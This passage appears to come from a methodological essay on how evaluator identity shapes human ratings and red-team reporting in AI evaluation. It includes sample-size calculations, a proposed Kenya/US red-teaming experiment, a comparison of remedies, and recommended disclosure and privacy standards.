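The table divides 1,000 Kenyan raters per evaluator country among different numbers of evaluators. It assumes a ρ of 0.05 and a σ of 20 percentage points, where σ here describes the share of answers each rater marks. The last column gives the smallest reporting effect the study would have an 80% chance of detecting.

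| Evaluators per country | Raters for each | Standard error | Floor with unlimited raters | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.32σ | 0.32σ | 18 points |
| 5 | 200 | 0.15σ | 0.14σ | 8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.11σ | 0.10σ | 6 points |
| 50 | 20 | 0.06σ | 0.04σ | 3.5 points |

The detectable effects are slightly optimistic, because they treat ρ as known.

Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes plans for a trial of breastfeeding support with 20 teams of midwives in each arm. The trial aimed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. If the correlation within teams was 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough. If it was 0.07, no number of women per team would be enough, because the trial couldn't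 reliably detect a rise of less than about 12 points.

Hemming and colleagues also give a quick check. The number of clusters in each arm must be greater than ρ times the number of people that arm would need if all the answers were independent. Detecting the rise from 40% to 50% needs 385 people per arm, so at ρ = 0.05 the study needs more than 19 evaluators from each country.

The correlation might be much smaller when raters only read an evaluator's messages. At ρ = 0.005, one evaluator per country would give the same floor as ten at ρ = 0.05. But researchers need several evaluators to estimate ρ, so a pilot would be a good first step.

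Each evaluator should also work with raters from both countries. If she is good at putting people at ease, she will then do so with both groups, and her manner will cancel out of the matching effect. It won't cancel out if she gets on better with one group, as an American who grew up in Nairobi might with Kenyans, so the study still needs several evaluators. In the Virginia Tech study, an evaluator's manner could not cancel out because all the participants were Indian.

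### A parallel experiment for red teaming

Red teamers choose what to ask the model rather than judging a fixed set of answers, so the experiment has to record what they try as well as what they report. Testers in Kenya and the United States would get the same version of the model, a blank account and two hours. Half of those in each country would look for failures that could harm users in Kenya, and the other half for failures that could harm users in the United States, so each set of users would have both matched and unmatched testers. Within that limit, testers would choose their own targets, as OpenAI's testers often do in exploratory exercises, according to Ahmad and colleagues. A coin toss would decide whether each tester reports to a Kenyan or an American evaluator.

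All evaluators have to receive identical instructions. Feffer and colleagues found that naming a different type of risk in the instructions changed the results about as much as testing a different model did. If only the Kenyan evaluators' instructions included an extra example about hate speech, its effect could easily be mistaken for an effect of culture. Evaluators should also use the same interface, since Ahmad and colleagues note that a chat window encourages exploration while a labelling form steers testers towards particular tasks.

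Before the session, researchers could ask testers which harms worry them. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends surveying red teamers' views of harm and having them write statements about their background and perspective. If a tester lists tribal insults but never tests for them, she may have thought the evaluator wouldn't be interested.

The researchers would keep every conversation, whether or not the tester reported it. Judges from both countries would label every reported finding and a random sample of the unreported conversations, without knowing who had tested the model or who had received the report. If the judges check one in ten of the unreported conversations and find four failures, about 40 went unreported.

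Suppose the Kenyan testers' conversations contain 100 failures whether the evaluator is Kenyan or American, but the testers report 80 to Kenyan evaluators and 60 to American ones. The gap of 20 failures is a reporting effect, since the testers had the same number to report in both cases. If their conversations contained only 70 failures with American evaluators, the evaluator would also have changed what the testers looked for or how hard they pushed the model.

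The result may depend on who decides what counts as a failure. If the study counted only failures that judges from both countries recognise, it would leave out insults that Americans don't understand, and testers may be least willing to explain those insults to an American. The researchers should therefore calculate the reporting rate separately for failures that only the Kenyan judges marked.

When testers choose their own targets, one group may pick harder ones and find less for that reason. In a second session, everyone could review the same 20 transcripts with planted failures, which would measure reporting without differences in what people chose to test. Testers also have to know that the researchers keep the conversations, which may make them report more than usual. The experiment could then underestimate how much red teamers normally leave out.

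### Which remedy suits which problem?

Few developers will run the full experiment for every project. The usual remedies are cheaper, but they correct different things.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Match evaluator and respondent | Politeness towards outsiders, and silence about things outsiders wouldn't understand | Pressure from the respondent's own group remains, and testers may have to provoke insults against themselves |
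| Assign evaluators at random | Differences between groups that arise because one group gets more matched evaluators | Reporting effects stay in the data, and every evaluator must be able to work with every group |
| Use several evaluators | One person's habits | Anything the evaluators have in common remains, and there are more people to train and pay |
| Hide the client | Guesses about what a particular company wants | Raters may guess anyway, and they know less about the job they are accepting |
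| Remove the evaluator | Reactions to a face, voice or accent | Instructions and the threat of rejection remain, and nobody asks follow-up questions |

Matching makes most sense when the aim is to find as many faults as possible and somebody can check the extra reports. It is a poor choice for comparing groups because it covers only two of the four combinations of evaluator group and respondent group.

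For ordinary preference data, the best compromise is probably to hide which answer the developer favours and assign raters at random to several coordinators. The developer can do both without hiding its name. Full secrecy is harder to justify, because *CrowdWorkSheets* asks developers to tell workers enough to decide whether to accept a task's risks. A rater might reasonably refuse to help train a military chatbot, for example. A developer with a good reason to hide its name could describe the purpose and risks at the start, reveal its name at the end and let raters withdraw their data.

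Random assignment also gives the developer an easy way to check data it already has. Harvey and colleagues mention a study in which a program could identify who had written a test example from the example alone, a sign that the data contained information they shouldn't have. A developer could similarly train a program to guess a coordinator's country from the ratings, then test it on new coordinators. If it does better than chance on a reasonable number of them, the coordinators have probably influenced the ratings.

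### What should a report disclose?

Published studies often give too little detail for readers to look for any of these effects. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The model's extractions matched a checked sample about as well as people's did.

| Detail | Share of tasks reporting it |
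|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Published guidelines | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Raters' training | 18.7% |

The true shares may be lower, because the search favoured papers that mention human raters in the title or abstract. Tasks that evaluated a model's output had worse documentation than tasks that created a dataset. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that 23% of papers in which people evaluated long AI-written texts didn't give the number of raters. A checklist that the field's main conferences introduced in 2022 doesn't seem to have helped much. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting was already improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards.

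Their 26 categories include raters' age, country and politics, but nothing about the evaluator. *CrowdWorkSheets* comes closer. It has questions about the exact instructions, the pay and how workers could contact the developer, but none about who the workers thought the client was. Survey research has a better model. Olson and colleagues recommend including at least an anonymous code for each interviewer in public data files, and stating whether and how interviewers were matched to respondents.

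A report on preference data or red teaming could combine these standards by giving

- the exact instructions and whatever the respondents learned about the client
- a code for each evaluator, with her country and working languages
- how the developer paired evaluators with respondents
- how many people refused, dropped out or had work rejected under each evaluator
- each respondent's country and language, and how the developer defined them
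- the individual ratings, or for red teaming the number of conversations as well as the number of findings.

If a company can't publish its red-team instructions word for word, Feffer and colleagues suggest that it describe their main features, such as which risks they list. Otherwise readers can't tell whether testers found few failures because the model is safe or because the instructions directed them to look for other problems.

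Recording identity can compromise participants' privacy. Five age bands, three genders, four levels of education and six religions make 360 combinations, so in a dataset of 200 raters many people would be the only one with their combination. Anyone who knew that a colleague had taken part could then look up her ratings of jokes about her own religion. The evaluators are even easier to recognise because there are so few of them.

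*CrowdWorkSheets* warns developers to take extra care not to make workers identifiable when they publish such details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues add that researchers shouldn't respond to calls for better reporting by collecting sensitive data they don't need or that could put people at risk. The mixed model above needs only a country and a code for each person. A developer that also wants to study religion or ethnicity could publish group totals and let outside researchers analyse the full records under supervision. That would protect the raters better, but fewer people could check the results.
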